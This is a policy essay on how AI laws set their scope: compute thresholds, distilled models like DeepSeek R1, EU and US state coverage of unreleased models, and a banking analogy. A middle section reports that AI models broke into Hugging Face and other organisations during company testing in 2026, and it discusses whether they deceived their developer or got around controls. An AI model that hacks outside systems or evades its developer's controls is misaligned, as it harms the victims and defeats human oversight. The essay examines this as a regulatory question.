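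The compute a model uses while answering also matters, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argued about OpenAI's reasoning models. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, accept that a training compute threshold could miss models that rely heavily on compute while answering. But they note that among models using the same amount of compute to answer, those with more training compute tend to do better. Training compute therefore remains a fair way to rank models, although a model just below a fixed threshold will be more capable each year.

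The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a well-known example in January 2025, when it released a reasoning model named R1. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a hard mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, which had come out in full only the month before. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3. It reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words), with 37 billion of the model's parameters, or adjustable numbers, in use for each one. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so the total was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP:

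6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The compute used to train DeepSeek's V3 was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the states'. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 added comparatively little compute.

DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the same problems, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's small reasoning model, o1-mini. A company that could not afford to train a model like R1 could have done this distillation.

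These mathematics scores don't show that R1 could help anyone cause a catastrophe, and R1 was not ahead of the best American models. But it showed that a company can come close to the frontier without crossing either threshold. The European Commission could still designate such a model, whereas state officials would have to wait for their legislature.

Arnold and Bernardo still prefer compute as a first filter because they consider it hard to game and because it lets companies tell easily whether a law applies to them. They suggest combining it with capability tests. They would treat distilled models differently depending on the duty, so a company need not file the same paperwork for a model and its distilled copy, but a rule meant to prevent a particular danger may have to cover both. They also want legislators to state the law's purpose in its text, so that an agency updating the threshold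 can add dangerous small models without extending the law to everyday chatbots.

They warn that a threshold can be both too wide and too narrow. By 2030, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might cover a hundred models that nobody worries about but miss a distilled model that can help an amateur make a pathogen. Raising the threshold would exempt the harmless models but still miss the dangerous one, and lowering it enough to cover the dangerous one would also bring in more harmless ones.

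### Models that nobody has released

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the most serious escape of 2026. OpenAI had been running an internal evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The break-in had nothing to do with the size of a model or the meaning of AI. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's later technical report gave an internal research model "the broadest confirmed role". Ten days after OpenAI came forward, Anthropic announced that its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026).

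These models are undisputedly AI, but most duties under the EU Act begin when a company places a model on the EU market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis in Chinese, notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2 separately exempts research and testing on AI systems and models before they reach the market. According to Uuk's summary, the *New York Times* therefore described the incident as falling into a "murky area" for enforcement.

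The exclusion is part of a definition, but it concerns timing. Even a law that defined AI broadly enough to include every spreadsheet would not have covered the incident if its duties began only at release.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU Act leaves these models out. The law firm Weil says the Act generally doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, as long as the model isn't essential to providing a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. An unreleased model might fail the first condition if its developer relies on it to write the code for a commercial chatbot, and might well fail the second if it breaks into another company's systems.

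Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues for wider coverage. Inside a frontier company, a model usually works as part of a larger system, with tools and permissions. Apollo reads one of the Act's recitals to mean that a model counts as placed on the market once the company has built it into a system of its own. Andrš also thinks companies can't assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope.

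Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required OpenAI to report its incident but may not require companies to report future ones. OpenAI did tell the AI Office, but a company whose incident involved only unreleased models might decide it had no duty to report it. The AI Office would then have to learn of the incident from the victim or the press.

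The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic despite the uncertainty, though lawyers were contesting the Act's reach by October (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In early December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open that month. One obstacle is that the July break-in happened before the office could impose fines. If the office opens a case, the courts may eventually decide how far the Act covers internal models.

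The American state laws have a different gap. Their duties can begin before a release, but a developer may not have to report an incident like the one in July. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the July incident with the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that the California, New York and Illinois acts define in the same words. Three kinds require actual harm, of at least bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and only in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

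Arnold and Llerena thought the July incident might meet parts of this test but doubted that it met all of them. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to finish a task. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to establish, because the break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial loss. Developers have to report an incident only if it meets the definition, but officials would often need the report to find out whether it does.

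They recommend reporting model theft and loss of control even when no one is hurt, along with surprising evidence of advanced abilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. They also warn that if a company must report what its risk assessments find but has no duty to assess risks thoroughly, it has a reason to run fewer tests.

Closing either gap would add few firms to a regulator's list, since few companies test unreleased frontier models. The regulator would have more work to do on each firm, but much less than if the law also covered thousands of hiring tools. A legislature worried about diluting oversight can therefore extend a frontier law to earlier stages of development while keeping its scope narrow.

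### A size threshold in banking

Congress has narrowed a US banking law to concentrate on the biggest firms. After the 2008 financial crisis, it required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, decide which of the stricter rules to keep for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed chose much lighter requirements for most of them.

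Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It collapsed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw their money all at once. Although the bank had less than $250 billion in assets, officials feared that the panic would spread and guaranteed all its deposits.

The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own supervision concluded that the lighter rules, and a change in attitude that came with them, had made supervision less effective. Under the older rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023, which would have given supervisors a clear violation to act on. The bank passed the $100 billion mark in 2021, but because of transition periods it would not have had to take the Fed's own stress test until 2024. Like the unreleased models, it was large enough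 to worry about before the duties began.

The review blamed the bank's managers first. Besides the thresholds, it also faulted supervisors for being slow to make the bank fix problems they already knew about. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. The review was the work of one member of the Fed's board, Michael Barr, who favoured stricter rules. Another governor, Michelle Bowman, objected that the rest of the board had not reviewed it before publication.

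Bank supervision also suggests that a narrow law may not free staff for the worst cases. Lighter rules for mid-sized banks did not lead to a larger team supervising the rest. Between 2016 and 2022, the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

The comparison with AI has limits. Banks report their assets regularly, and more efficient lending does not make a $200 billion bank as dangerous as a $1 trillion one. AI developers, however, find ways to get more from the same compute, so a compute threshold probably goes out of date faster than a limit on assets. Silicon Valley Bank also remained under supervision after it moved to a lighter tier, and examiners still visited and recorded its problems. In California, New York or Illinois, a developer whose models all fall below the threshold has no examiner under the frontier acts.
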